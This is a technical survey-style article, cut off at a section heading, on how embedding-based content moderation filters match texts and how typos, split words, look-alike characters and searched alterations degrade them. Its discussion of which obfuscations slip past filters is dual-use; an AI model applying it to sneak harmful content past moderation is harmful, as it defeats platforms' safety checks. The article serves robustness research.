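# Robustness of embedding-based content filters to character-level obfuscation

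## How embedding-based content filters work and what character-level obfuscation is

An embedding-based content filter screens a text, such as a forum post, a chat message or a request to an image generator, by comparing it with texts that people have already labelled as harmful or harmless. A model called an encoder turns each text into a sentence embedding, a vector of hundreds of numbers, and is trained to give texts with similar meanings nearby vectors. If a new text's vector is close to that of a known harmful text, the filter blocks the new text or passes it to a human moderator.

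Character-level obfuscation means altering the characters, spacing or case of a text while keeping it readable to a person, as in "Hell0 w0rld". Most such changes are accidental, but *Misspellings in natural language processing*, a survey by Sperduti and Moreo (2026), also describes misspellings written to evade moderation tools and spam filters. It therefore matters whether filters that match text by meaning still work when the characters change but the meaning doesn't, and the answer isn't obvious.

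Word blocklists, which are older than embedding-based filters, catch any text containing a forbidden string. If the forbidden word is "cabbage", a blocklist misses both "leafy green vegetable" and the misspelling "cababge", because neither contains that string. An operator can add variants by hand, but 382 different strings are a single-letter edit away from "cabbage", not counting edits that use spaces, digits or Cyrillic letters. *Case as Judge* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists this sensitivity to linguistic variation among the weaknesses of automated moderation from keyword filters onwards. Embeddings handle the rewording, since a good encoder places "leafy green vegetable" near "cabbage", but they don't necessarily handle the misspelling.

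### From text to decision

The stored collection of labelled examples is the library. Write $t_1,\dots,t_n$ for the examples, $y_i$ for the label of $t_i$, $E$ for the encoder and $z_i=E(t_i)$ for the embedding of each example, which the operator computes once and keeps. When a new text $x$ arrives, the filter computes $E(x)$ and measures how near it lies to the stored vectors, usually by cosine similarity

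$$s_i=\frac{E(x)\cdot z_i}{\lVert E(x)\rVert\,\lVert z_i\rVert}$$

or by Euclidean distance $d_i=\lVert E(x)-z_i\rVert$. If the operator scales all vectors to length one, then $d_i^2=2-2s_i$, so both measures put the library in the same order and the choice hardly matters.

What remains is to turn similarities into a decision. The simplest way is a **threshold rule**: block $x$ if any harmful example is similar enough,

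$$\max_{i:\,y_i=\text{harmful}} s_i\ \ge\ \tau .$$

*Embedding-based Retrieval in Multimodal Content Moderation* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of this kind that TikTok runs on videos. The system scores each new video by its highest cosine similarity to any "seed" video in a set, and different score thresholds trigger different actions, such as a human review or a restriction on the video.

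A **voting rule** looks at the $k$ nearest library items, $N_k(x)$, and takes the commonest label among them:

$$\hat y(x)=\arg\max_{\ell}\ \bigl|\{i\in N_k(x): y_i=\ell\}\bigr| .$$

Lu and colleagues built a more cautious version for the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu. A frozen model first condenses each post into a structured summary that keeps the suspicious phrases verbatim, and the encoder embeds that summary. The system then retrieves the 16 nearest of 40,000 past cases. Each case has its own threshold $\tau_i$ and votes only if $s_i\ge\tau_i$. If no case qualifies, the post goes to a human reviewer. This review step could matter a good deal for obfuscated text, because a simple threshold rule would let through a garbled post that resembles nothing in the library.

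Under a **classifier rule**, retrieval only gathers evidence, and a further model $g$ makes the decision:

$$\text{block } x \ \text{ if } \ g\bigl(x,\{(t_i,y_i,s_i): i\in N_k(x)\}\bigr)\ge\tau .$$

Meta's Class-RAG, covered in its own section below, gives the retrieved examples to a language model. *Like a Good Nearest Neighbor* (Bates and Gurevych, 2023) uses less compute. It appends the nearest neighbour's label and distance to the new text, embeds the result again and runs an ordinary classifier on it. In both designs, bad neighbours can mislead the model that makes the decision, but that model still has the text itself to work from.

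Plain voting can perform poorly. On a set of insincere questions, with the most imbalanced mix of labels, Bates and Gurevych's three-neighbour vote averaged 14.4 out of 100 in average precision (a ranking measure explained below), against 31.8 for a logistic regression on embeddings from the same kind of fine-tuned encoder. Some of that gap may come from the measure, since three equal votes can produce only four different scores and so rank items coarsely. But the classifier rule can be slow. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, gave vision-language models earlier moderation decisions as examples. The best version did about as well as giving them the written policy, but took more than six times as long on open-weight models.

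Operators like this family of filters because a new example takes effect as soon as it enters the library, with no retraining. Liang and colleagues report that TikTok could act on a new harmful trend within a day, whereas updating a classifier took five days on average. On three live trends, their system caught over 95% of the videos, while the existing classifier, which had not been trained on them, caught under 3%. Microsoft's rapid custom categories offer the same advantage. When a platform's policy changes, Lu and colleagues relabel cases without changing any model. But this convenience depends on a frozen encoder, so the way the encoder handles unusual spelling carries over to the filter.

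### What the encoder receives

An encoder receives text as tokens rather than letters. A tokenizer first cuts the text into these tokens, which come from a fixed vocabulary, and the model looks up a learned vector for each. Common words have their own tokens, but the tokenizer splits rarer strings into several pieces, which is why the method is called subword tokenization.

BERT, a 2018 Google language model whose descendants include many sentence encoders, splits words into pieces using a method called WordPiece. WordPiece takes the longest piece in its vocabulary that matches the start of the word, then the longest that matches the start of what remains, and so on. Nayak, Timmapathini and colleagues (2020), in *Domain adaptation challenges of BERT in tokenization and sub-word representations*, ran "cabbage" and three misspellings through the version of BERT that ignores case. The table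 gives their output, plus two rows for case and spacing. A piece marked ## continues the word before it.

| Input | Tokens | Cosine similarity to "cabbage" |
|---|---|---|
| cabbage | cabbage | 1 |
| cabbagee | cabbage, ##e | 0.63 |
| cababge | cab, ##ab, ##ge | 0.44 |
| ccabbage | cc, ##ab, ##bag, ##e | 0.33 |
| CABBAGE | cabbage (follows from lowercasing) | 1 |
| cab bage | cab, bag, ##e (schematic) | not measured |
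| onion | onion | 0.88 |

In the table, "cabbage" is more similar to "onion" than to a misspelling of "cabbage". The error near the start of the word lowers the similarity most, because every later split by the tokenizer depends on the first. Over a larger collection of real spelling errors, Nayak and colleagues found an average similarity between a word and its misspelling of 0.47 when the error was near the beginning and 0.55 when it was near the end. These are raw BERT vectors for isolated words, averaged over the pieces. An encoder trained to compare sentences may do better, and the rest of a sentence gives it context, so the table illustrates the mechanism but doesn't measure the performance of any filter.

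Kumar, Makhija and Gupta (2020), in *Noisy Text Data*, trace BERT's trouble with typos to its tokenizer, which splits misspelled words into pieces. In their example, "natuee", a misspelling of "nature", becomes nat, ##ue and ##e, which can't be sensibly combined to recover the original meaning. Other tokenizers also split misspelled words. In *From Tokens to Words* (2024), misspelling "development" as "develoment" turns one token into three.

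Tokenizers differ most plainly in how they handle case. An "uncased" tokenizer lowercases everything first, so capitals never reach the model. It usually strips accents as well: Hugging Face's course page *Normalization and pre-tokenization* shows "Héllò hôw are ü?" turning into "hello how are u?". A "cased" tokenizer keeps the difference. In the one for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, "Hello world!" becomes tokens 9906, 1917 and 0 (Cook, 2025, *The difference between tokens and words*), while "hello world" becomes 15339 and 1917 (Cook, *Practical consequences of tokenization details*). The numbers 9906 and 15339 have no built-in connection, so the model has to learn from its training data that they represent the same word. Lowercasing is a fixed part of the model, so an operator can't switch it on or off at will. According to Apache OpenNLP's *Package opennlp.tools.tokenize*, using an uncased model without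 its lowercasing step turns every capitalised word into an "unknown" token.

Spaces have less predictable effects. One tokenizer encodes " world" with its leading space as token 1917, but "world" at the start of a text as token 14957. BERT's tokenizer drops a doubled space between words, while GPT-2's keeps it as an extra token, so the same typo changes GPT-2's input but not BERT's. A space inside a word changes the model's input with all of these tokenizers.

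*When Is Noise Response Universal?* (2026) compares how much character noise and word noise change the token sequence at the same nominal level, 0.1. Character noise changed it 7.8 times as much as word noise for the WordPiece tokenizer behind two popular embedding models, MiniLM and BGE, and 9.8 times as much for a SentencePiece tokenizer. Part of that ratio is probably arithmetic, since garbling one character in ten alters about four in ten five-letter words. The rest is consistent with the cabbage table. *TokSuite* (2025) reports that character noise tends to affect tokenizers that keep whole words as single tokens more than those that use smaller pieces, because a garbled word no longer matches its single token and is split into several.

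### The alterations, one by one

Most studies in this field use some version of the list below. It adapts the eight alterations that *Class-RAG* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2024) applied to its test prompts. Edit distance is the number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn the original text into the altered text.

| Alteration | "Hello world" becomes | Edit distance | Effect on tokens |
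|---|---|---|---|
| Change of case | HELLO WORLD | 9 | None if the tokenizer lowercases; otherwise new tokens |
| Typo | Hello worls | 1 | The word usually breaks into pieces |
| Split word | Hello worl d | 1 | Two fragments that look like separate words |
| Merged words | Helloworld | 1 | One long string, which the tokenizer may cut in the wrong place |
| Inserted spaces | He llo wor ld | 2 | Several fragments |
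| Inserted punctuation | He'll'o 'wo'rl'd | 5 | BERT's tokenizer isolates each mark and leaves scraps between |
| Look-alike characters | Hell0 world | 1 | A different character, so different pieces |
| Added text | PK Hello world | 3 | The original words survive beside new ones |

Edit distance poorly predicts how much an obfuscation affects a filter. Capitalizing text produces the largest edit distance but doesn't affect an uncased encoder. Replacing one Latin "o" with a Cyrillic "о" has an edit distance of only 1, and no reader would notice it, but it can change the encoder's input.

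Tran (2026) catalogues 68 alterations in *perturber*, an IBM software library for altering text in controlled ways. They include invisible zero-width spaces between letters and doubled letters for emphasis. Tran warns that "typos" may refer to different edits in different studies. Experimenters also can't assume that altered text stays readable. When Tran had a language model judge whether altered texts kept their meaning, word-level edits passed only 74% of the time. This figure is rough because Tran used only six input texts and counted synonym swaps as well as typos as word-level edits.

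### Accident, blind alteration and search

The same character change can reach a filter for different reasons. **Accidental noise** consists of the unintentional errors people make when they type fast or spell badly. A **blind alteration** is a fixed change, such as putting everything in capitals, that someone applies to every text without knowing how the filter will respond. A **searched alteration** is a change that someone finds by searching for one that works on a particular text against a particular filter.

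*Adv-BERT* (2020) shows that the harm a typo does depends heavily on which word it is in. A BERT model classified the sentiment of clean sentences with 92.9% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 86.1% with one typo in a randomly chosen word, to 69.0% with one in the word that mattered most to the model, and only to 91.7% with one in the word that mattered least. The advantage of targeting important words shrank as typos were added, and at seven per sentence random placement did just as much harm, but most filters will have to handle texts with one or two.

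For a threshold filter the difference is one between an average and a minimum. Let $A(x)$ be the set of permitted alterations of a harmful text $x$. Random noise tests the typical value of $\max_i s_i$ over $A(x)$. A search looks for

$$\min_{x'\in A(x)}\ \max_i\ \cos\bigl(E(x'),z_i\bigr),$$

which can never exceed the average over the same set and may lie far below it. Bad news therefore carries over in one direction: a filter that fails on random typos will fail against someone who chooses them. Good news doesn't carry over at all. Nor does a result for one blind alteration, say capitals, tell anyone much about another, say look-alikes, since the tokenizer may erase the one and choke on the other.

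### Measuring whether a filter still works

At a fixed threshold, a filter has a recall (the share of harmful items it catches) and a precision (the share of its catches that are harmful). Lowering the threshold usually raises recall and lowers precision. The precision-recall curve plots one against the other over all thresholds, and the area under it, AUPRC, summarises how well the filter's scores rank harmful items above harmless ones. A perfect ranking has an AUPRC of 1, while a random ranking has an AUPRC equal to the share of harmful items in the test set. Majumdar and colleagues found 2.7% of 1,000 random posts on the social network Bluesky unsafe, so a random ranking would score about 0.03 there, compared with 0.5 on a test set that is half harmful.

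AUC, the area under the ROC curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful item scores above a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 regardless of the share of harmful items. This makes AUC easier to compare between test sets, but it can also make a filter look better than it is when harmful items are rare. For example, if 27 of 1,000 posts are harmful, a filter that catches 80% of the harmful posts and flags 5% of the harmless ones produces about 22 correct catches and 49 false alarms, a precision of 31%. Liang and colleagues' baseline classifier had an AUC of 0.85 but an area under the precision-recall curve of only 0.35.

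Retrieval experiments test whether searching a library with an altered text still returns the original. They often report mean average precision. A query's average precision is the average of the precision values at each correct item in the ranked results, and mean average precision is the mean of these scores over all queries. If a query has only one correct item, its average precision is one divided by that item's rank, so an original in second place scores 0.5.

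All of these measures evaluate ranking, but a deployed threshold filter doesn't rank texts. Suppose clean harmful texts have similarities around 0.85 to their nearest library item, harmless texts have similarities around 0.4, and the operator sets $\tau=0.8$. If an alteration pulls every harmful text down to 0.65, the harmful texts still outrank all the harmless ones, so AUPRC and AUC both stay at 1, but the filter catches none of them. An operator who knew about the shift could lower the threshold to 0.6, but operators normally set thresholds on ordinary text. Tests that alter both harmful and harmless items can also miss a problem, because both sets of scores may drift together and keep their order, whereas a live filter has to separate a few altered harmful texts from many mostly ordinary ones.

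## When a changed embedding changes the filter's decision

An altered text gets past an embedding-based filter only if its embedding moves far enough to change the decision. The distance required depends on the original embedding's position, and geometry can be used to calculate a distance that is always too small to change the decision.

### The margin condition

Suppose a harmful text $x$ lies at Euclidean distance $a$ from the nearest harmful example in the library and at a larger distance $b$ from the nearest harmless one. A filter that copies the nearest example's label blocks $x$. Someone then changes $x$ to $x'$, which moves its embedding a distance of $\delta=\lVert E(x')-E(x)\rVert$.

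By the triangle inequality, one side of a triangle can't be longer than the other two together. The altered text is therefore at most $a+\delta$ from the harmful example and at least $b-\delta$ from every harmless one. The nearest label can't change as long as $a+\delta<b-\delta$, which is the same as

$$\delta<\frac{b-a}{2}.$$

*RetrievalGuard* (Wu, Zhang and Huang, 2022) proves this for image search, but the proof does not depend on images. The nearest example may change, but it will still be harmful. The same condition applies to a three-neighbour vote if $a$ and $b$ are the distances to the second-nearest harmful and second-nearest harmless examples. If the filter instead blocks anything within distance $t$ of a harmful example, the text stays blocked if $a+\delta\le t$, where $a$ is again the distance to the nearest harmful example.

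For vectors of length one with $a=0.40$, $b=0.70$ and $t=0.60$, the nearest label stays the same if the embedding moves by less than 0.15. Since $d^2=2-2s$, this corresponds to a cosine similarity above about 0.989 between the clean and altered texts. The threshold rule allows a movement of 0.20, or a cosine of 0.98. An altered text with a cosine of 0.90 to the original has moved by $\sqrt{0.2}\approx 0.45$, about three times the safe distance for the nearest label. It could be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.83 from the harmful example, so a cosine of 0.90 doesn't guarantee that either rule will keep its decision.

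The filter's decision may stay the same even when this condition isn't met, because the condition assumes the embedding moves in the worst direction. If the embedding moves in a direction unrelated to the library, all its cosine similarities shrink by the same factor, here 0.90. The similarity to the harmful example falls from 0.92 to 0.83, and the similarity to the harmless one falls from 0.755 to 0.68. The harmful example is still the nearest, so the label doesn't change, and the text still narrowly passes the 0.82 threshold for being flagged. If the embedding moves towards the harmful examples, the text becomes easier to catch.

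For one harmful and one harmless example a distance $D$ apart, the slack is the smallest movement that reaches the boundary between them, which is $(b^2-a^2)/(2D)$. In the example this is close to 0.15 if the text lies almost directly between the two, but 0.21 if $D=0.8$. *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers* (2022) gives algorithms for computing the exact minimum, and lower bounds on it, when a classifier compares inputs with stored prototypes. Trying out alterations can't supply a lower bound. *Evaluating the Robustness of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers* (2019) explains that a successful attack, whatever the algorithm, shows only that the smallest change that alters the decision is no bigger than the one it found.

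### What this means for the library and the threshold

A denser library of harmful examples reduces $a$, the distance from the original text's embedding to the nearest example, so obfuscation has to move the embedding further to evade the filter. For a repost of a text already in the library, $a=0$, and the threshold rule still catches the text if its embedding moves by up to 0.60. A harmful text on a new subject starts further from the examples, so a smaller movement can evade the filter.

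Adding harmless examples that resemble harmful ones prevents false alarms, but it also makes $b$ smaller for nearby harmful texts. The condition applies equally to harmless texts, so where the two kinds are close together, a typo could get a harmless message blocked.

Raising the threshold makes the filter more robust but causes more false alarms. To be certain of catching every alteration with a cosine of 0.90 in the example, the operator would need $t\approx0.83$, and the filter would then block everything with a cosine above about 0.66 to any harmful example. With the raw BERT vectors in the table above, even the original threshold would block "onion", which scored 0.88 against "cabbage".

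When stored embeddings are close together, a small change in the query's embedding can change which ones are nearest to it. *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders* (2025) measures this effect by comparing the change in search rankings with the distance the query's embedding moved. High brittleness is bad for a search engine but not necessarily for a filter, since replacing one harmful neighbour with another doesn't change the filter's decision.

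### Why a small edit can cause a large movement

The margin condition limits movement in the embedding space, whereas obfuscation changes characters in the input. Relating the two requires a Lipschitz constant, a number $L$ such that an input change of a given size moves the embedding by at most $L$ times that size. Any input change smaller than $(b-a)/(2L)$ would then leave the filter's decision unchanged.

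This works for images. Wu and colleagues add random noise to many copies of an image and average their embeddings, which gives a known $L$. *Smoothed Embeddings for Certified Few-Shot Learning* (2022) does something similar for classes represented by an average embedding, and *Feature-Space Smoothing* (2026) derives a guarantee for matching images to texts that grows with the gap between the best match and the other candidates. But letters, unlike pixels, can't change by tiny amounts. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) notes that the usual constant doesn't directly apply to text, and offers edit distance as the replacement for numerical distance.

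The tokenizer complicates the use of edit distance because it can turn one swapped letter into several new tokens, as it did with "cababge". In *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, 10% character noise produced token edits equal to 66–86% of the sequence's length across five tokenizers. Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025) note in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* that nobody has a method for computing a tokenizer's Lipschitz constant, and that transformers, the networks inside most modern encoders, have no finite one. Vectors of length one can be at most 2 apart, but that bound is too loose to be useful.

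If the system erases an alteration before the text reaches the encoder, that alteration can't change the filter's decision. For example, if the tokenizer lowercases everything, "HELLO WORLD" and "hello world" have the same embedding. Defences that map clusters of similar words to one form, covered later, work the same way. For all other alterations, the change in the embedding has to be measured, as in the experiments in the next section.

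### Verifying regions of the embedding space

Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2025), in *NLP verification*, avoid the tokenizer problem by verifying only the small two-layer network that classifies sentence embeddings after the encoder has produced them. The network recognises questions like "Are you a robot?" on one dataset and medical questions on another. A program called a verifier tries to prove that the network gives the right answer at every point in a box in the embedding space, including points that no test sentence maps to.

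The difficulty is choosing the boxes. The table shows the share of boxes that a verifier called ERAN could prove, and the share of newly generated altered sentences that fell inside any of the boxes, whether or not ERAN could prove them. The alterations included typos, word changes and, for medical questions, rephrasings.

| Boxes | Robot: proved | Robot: sentences inside | Medical: proved | Medical: sentences inside |
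|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small cube around each sentence (±0.005) | 88.7% | 2.0% | 97.9% | 0.1% |
| Larger cube around each sentence (±0.05) | 0% | 38.5% | 5.0% | 28.5% |
| One box for the whole class | 0% | 50.9% | 0% | 37.1% |
| Box fitted to each sentence's altered versions | 1.8% | 47.7% | 50.1% | 28.7% |

The small cubes are easy to verify because they contain almost no altered sentences. Even with 30 network inputs, a cube's corners are only 0.027 from its centre, and real alterations usually move the embedding further. On the medical set, the cubes contained 10 of 11,209 altered sentences. Boxes fitted to actual alterations give a better trade-off because they extend further in the directions in which edits move the embedding and less in others.

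Casadio and colleagues then retrained the network on the worst points they could find inside the boxes. The next table shows the share of boxes that Marabou, a more exact verifier, proved before and after training on boxes fitted to character-level alterations.

| Alteration | Example | Robot questions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated letter | Heello world | 9.5% → 45.9% | 66.8% → 78.0% |
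| Inserted letter | Heallo world | 9.7% → 38.2% | 64.7% → 77.5% |
| Swapped letters | Hlelo world | 8.1% → 36.6% | 64.4% → 78.7% |
| Neighbouring key | Hwllo world | 5.7% → 32.7% | 64.8% → 77.9% |
| Deleted letter | Helo world | 4.4% → 30.2% | 64.2% → 77.3% |

The dataset's subject made more difference than the kind of typo. The robot dataset has harmless near-misses such as "Are you a chump?", which probably leave little room around the real questions. Adding misspelled sentences to the training data didn't work as well as training on the worst points. On the medical set, it cut the share of proved character boxes from 64% to 37%. The experiment didn't include split words or look-alike characters, and it left out case changes because they didn't affect the embedding.

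In a final experiment that mixed typos, word changes and rephrasings, the best network had 73.5% of its medical boxes and 21.9% of its robot boxes proved. The proved boxes held 70.6% and 21.7% of the altered sentences. Those sentences appear to be the ones used to draw the boxes, so the second pair of figures mostly follows from the first and is weak evidence about new misspellings. Larger encoders did worse, with 20–25% of medical boxes proved. On the robot questions, robust training raised recall on altered sentences from 72% to 94% but lowered precision on clean ones from 96% to 85%.

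A box may be safe even if a verifier fails to prove it. On the same medical network and set of boxes, ERAN proved 57% safe, Marabou 82% and a third verifier, αβ-CROWN, 88%. None of them can handle the encoder, which is a bigger limitation. Casadio and colleagues put the limit at tens of millions of parameters, and the basic BERT model has about 110 million. The guarantee therefore covers an altered text only if its embedding falls in a proved box, and nothing ensures that it will.

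*Beyond Red-Teaming* (Kezins, Ekka and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to larger models that detect toxic text, including one built on Llama-3.1-8B. Kezins and colleagues verify only the last step, which turns the model's internal vector into a score. Every set of boxes they drew around the vectors of harmful texts contained a point that the classifier would pass as harmless. This is weaker evidence of a flaw than it sounds, because boxes in high-dimensional spaces are mostly empty and the researchers can't turn those points back into sentences. When they modelled the harmful texts as probability distributions instead, they certified coverage of 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT at each model's best threshold.

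### Guarantees that count edits

Other researchers start from the text and certify that no set of $r$ or fewer edits can change a classifier's output. The largest such $r$ for a given text is its certified radius.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues do this without a tokenizer. Their classifier is a convolutional network that reads single characters. It is simpler than a transformer, and they can calculate its Lipschitz constant with respect to edit distance. Dividing the classifier's lead over the runner-up class by that constant gives the certified radius, much as the margin condition divides a gap in distances. On a set of news articles, the method certified correct answers for 38.8% of texts against any single edit and 13.9% against any two.

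Checking every possible single edit showed that the same classifier withstood them all on 62% of the texts, so the certificate missed over a third of the robust cases. This brute-force check took 29 seconds per text, compared with 0.01 seconds for the certificate, and was impractical for two edits. The design also lowers accuracy. On movie-review sentences, ordinary training gave 86–89% accuracy with nothing certified, while training for certification gave 63–67% accuracy with 7–11% certified.

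Random deletion, which *RS-Del* (2023) introduced and *CERT-ED* (2024) adapted to text classification, works with transformers. It deletes each token with probability $p$ in many copies of the text, classifies each copy and takes a vote. If someone edits $r$ tokens, all of them are deleted with probability $p^r$, leaving a copy that the original could have produced. When a share $\mu$ of the original's copies are classified as harmful, at least $\mu-1+p^r$ of the altered text's copies must be too. With $p=0.9$ and $\mu=0.95$, five token edits cannot change a two-class filter's decision.

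This bound is difficult to meet for short messages. Even with a unanimous vote, certifying one token edit requires a deletion rate $p$ above 0.5, so the classifier has to recognise the text with more than half its tokens missing. The bound also counts edits to tokens rather than characters. With a subword tokenizer, "cababge" counts as three edits, which raises the required deletion rate to about 80% and would leave a ten-token message with two tokens on average.

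*AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) reduces the problem by deleting more from long texts than from short ones. Its mean certified radius was over 50% larger than that of earlier methods, and its accuracy was at most 2% lower. But each text needed 1,000 classifications for a prediction and another 4,000 for a certificate. The amount of computation is still a concern. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) looks for substitutes for certificates in general that need less computation, and it uses the deletion method for its edit-distance tests.

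None of this work certifies a nearest-neighbour text filter against character edits. *RobustMask* (2025) randomly masks words to certify the top results of a text search engine, rather than a decision to block a text. *CluCERT* (2025) covers classification by language models, but it measures edits by the number of replaced words, so it leaves out insertions and deletions. The closest match, *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026), certifies how far a text's embedding moves under a fixed list of alterations and gives no guarantee for any others. The certificate is useful only if edits that change the meaning move the embedding further than edits that preserve it, which held for 98–100% of long paragraphs but only 20–30% of short, deliberately difficult queries.

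The random-deletion proof would in principle carry over to a nearest-neighbour filter, since it treats the classifier as a black box that assigns a label to a text. But an operator would have to embed and look up a thousand randomly shortened copies of every message, and the embeddings of those copies would still have to be close to the right examples in the library.

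## Experiments on embedding models given noisy text

No one has proved a limit on how far a typo can move an ordinary encoder's embedding, so the evidence has to come from measurement. Yefan Tao, Gerald Friedland and Luyang Kong of Amazon published the most systematic measurements in *When Is Noise Response Universal?* (August 2026), which is also the source of the token counts given earlier. They randomly corrupted text at increasing rates and measured how much of its quality each encoder retained.

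### How fast quality falls

The study covers nine encoders with 23 to 335 million parameters, including the popular MiniLM, BGE and E5 models. All nine were trained contrastively to pull the embeddings of matching texts together and push those of other texts apart. Character noise replaces each character, with probability $\varepsilon$, by a random one, and word dropout deletes each word with probability $\varepsilon$. Tao and colleagues used 13 values of $\varepsilon$ from 0 to 0.5. At $\varepsilon=0.1$, character noise replaces about one character in "Hello world", which might become "Hellq world".

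Their main test was STS-B, a set of sentence pairs that people have rated for similarity. An encoder's score $\rho$ is the rank correlation between those ratings and the cosine similarities of its embeddings, so an encoder that orders the pairs exactly as people do scores 1. On clean text the nine scored between 0.80 and 0.88. To compare how fast they declined, Tao and colleagues fitted the curve

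$$\frac{\rho(\varepsilon)}{\rho(0)}=A\,e^{-k\varepsilon}+(1-A),$$

where $k$ is the decay rate and $1-A$ is the share of quality that survives any amount of noise. $A$ came out at about 1 for all nine encoders, which leaves a plain exponential, $e^{-k\varepsilon}$.

The table gives the share of their clean-text quality that the encoders kept on noisy text. The last column comes from SciFact, a search task run here with noisy queries and clean documents. Its score, nDCG@10, is higher when the right documents appear nearer the top of the first ten results.

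| Noise | Similarity ratings (STS-B) | Search (SciFact) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of words dropped | 87–89% | 92–97% |
| 30% of words dropped | 63–65% | not reported |
| 10% of characters replaced | 51–63% | 56–77% |

Under word dropout, the nine decay rates all fell between 1.41 and 1.57, so the encoders followed nearly the same curve. Under character noise, the rates ranged from 5.68 to 8.70. Those rates predict that 42–57% of quality survives at $\varepsilon=0.1$, but the measured range was 51–63%, so the formula overestimates the damage at this noise level. For one wrong character in fifty, closer to careless typing, it predicts that 84–89% survives.

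The next table lists the decay rate under character noise for each encoder and for four models that Tao and colleagues kept out of the main group.

| Model | Parameters | Decay rate $k$ |
|---|---|---|
| GTR-T5 base | 110M | 5.68 |
| MPNet base | 110M | 6.54 |
| E5 large | 335M | 7.21 |
| E5 base | 110M | 7.41 |
| BGE large | 335M | 7.97 |
| Nomic Embed | 137M | 8.28 |
| MiniLM, 12 layers | 33M | 8.34 |
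| MiniLM, 6 layers | 23M | 8.38 |
| BGE base | 110M | 8.70 |
| E5-Mistral (outside the main group) | 7B | 10.01 |
| BERT base, no sentence training | 110M | 12.91 |
| BERT large, no sentence training | 335M | 24.21 |
| RoBERTa base, no sentence training | 125M | 28.82 |

Raw BERT degrades much faster than any of the nine models. This suggests that the "cabbage" similarities given earlier, which came from raw BERT, overstate the problem for a filter with a proper sentence encoder. Tripling the size of E5 or BGE helped only a little.

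Training also explains why the curves for word dropout agree so well. Tao and colleagues gave eight pretrained models with different designs the same short contrastive training. They measured disagreement between the models by the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the models' curves divided by their mean. Training reduced it from 14.3% to 2.8% for word dropout, but only from 29.7% to 13.0% for character noise. An operator can therefore estimate an encoder's losses from missing words without running a test, but has to measure its losses from typos.

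### Why one changed character does so much damage

Tao and colleagues attribute the difference between character noise and word dropout to the way tokenizers break up misspelled words. Deleting a word leaves the other tokens unchanged, so at the same nominal rate, character noise disturbed the token sequence 4 to 10 times as much.

They tested this explanation in several ways. If the tokenizer causes encoders to disagree, those that share one should disagree less, and they did. The coefficient of variation under character noise was 14.2% across all nine encoders, 8.6% among those with BERT's tokenizer and 5.6% among the MiniLM models. This is fairly weak evidence, because related models share more than a tokenizer. The study's token counts also indicate that MiniLM and BGE use the same WordPiece tokenizer, so something other than the tokenizer must separate the two groups.

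Another test kept the share of corrupted characters fixed but grouped them into blocks. Twelve wrong characters in a row ruin two or three words, while twelve scattered ones can ruin twelve. As the blocks grew from 1 character to 12, the disturbance per token fell from 0.73 to 0.36 and the coefficient of variation fell from 14.3% to 5.6%. This links token disturbance to disagreement between encoders, which isn't quite the same as lost quality.

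The most direct test of tokenization's role used CANINE, a model that reads single characters instead of subwords. Tao and colleagues gave CANINE and three subword models the same contrastive training. With 10% of characters replaced, CANINE kept 70% of its clean score and the subword models kept 49–55%. All four kept 85–90% of their clean scores when 10% of words were missing, so CANINE wasn't simply more robust overall. CANINE still lost 30% of its clean score to character noise, and subword tokenization can't explain that loss.

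The researchers concede that counting disturbed tokens doesn't fully explain the damage. For the same amount of token disturbance, a word edit moves the embedding about three times as far as a character edit. Token disturbance also doesn't explain why GTR-T5 had the slowest decay of the nine models, even though character noise disturbed its token sequence more than those of the WordPiece encoders (0.86 against 0.72 per token).

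A rough calculation suggests that misspelling a word moves the embedding about as far as deleting it. One changed character disturbed 2.7–3.7 tokens and one deleted word disturbed 1.0–1.7, so a misspelled word disturbs two or three times as many tokens, but each disturbance moves the embedding only about a third as far. The quality scores are consistent with this. Character noise of 10% misspells about four in ten words. Deleting that many words would, at a decay rate of 1.5, leave 55% of the quality, which is within the 51–63% that Tao and colleagues measured for character noise. Most of the gap between the two kinds of noise may therefore come from the number of words they affect.

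This would help explain why, in the Adv-BERT experiment, the damage a typo did depended heavily on which word it was in. An encoder may embed "how to grow cababge" roughly like "how to grow", which still resembles other gardening questions. But if the misspelled word was the only one that made a message harmful, the rest may not resemble anything in the library.

### Training on noisy text, and where cleaning pays

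Tao and colleagues also tried to make an encoder more robust. They trained two copies of BERT identically, except that for one copy they replaced half of the matching sentence pairs with pairs of a clean sentence and its misspelled version. This lowered the decay rate under character noise from 8.4 to 6.2 and raised the quality retained at $\varepsilon=0.1$ from 52% to 59%, but slightly reduced quality on clean text. Training on a mixture of character, word and keyboard errors lowered the rate slightly further, to 5.8, and preserved the model's robustness to missing words.

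A gain of seven points is small compared with the gap of about 17 points between CANINE and the average subword model. The defences section below covers RoLASER and LEAF, two projects that train encoders specifically to ignore such alterations.

Tao and colleagues recommend spell-checking text and correcting scanning errors. They expect this cleaning to help most with embedding-based search, because encoders tolerate missing words but handle wrong characters badly. They expect less benefit for language models that generate text, whose output changed less sharply under character noise. An embedding-based filter is a type of embedding-based search system, so the advice should apply to it too. The recommendations are based on the decay curves, and the study didn't test any cleaning tools.

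### What random noise on a benchmark can't show

As explained earlier, average losses from random noise don't carry over to deliberate alterations. Tao and colleagues replaced at most half the characters, and at that level people couldn't read the text either, so the results at the highest noise levels are of little use for predicting the effect of obfuscation of any kind.

STS-B also isn't a moderation task, since it has no harmful class, library or threshold. Keeping 60% of a rank correlation doesn't mean that the altered text has a cosine of 0.6 to the original, so the figure can't be used in the margin condition from the previous section. The researchers computed cosines between clean and noisy sentences, but only to see how much the encoders differed. Their SciFact experiment is the closest to a filter because they matched noisy queries against clean stored texts. The encoders lost between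 a quarter and nearly half of their retrieval quality in that experiment.

The nine encoders are also small by current standards. Developers now build many of the strongest embedding models from large language models. E5-Mistral, the only such model in this study, decayed faster than all nine encoders.

### Embedding models built on large language models

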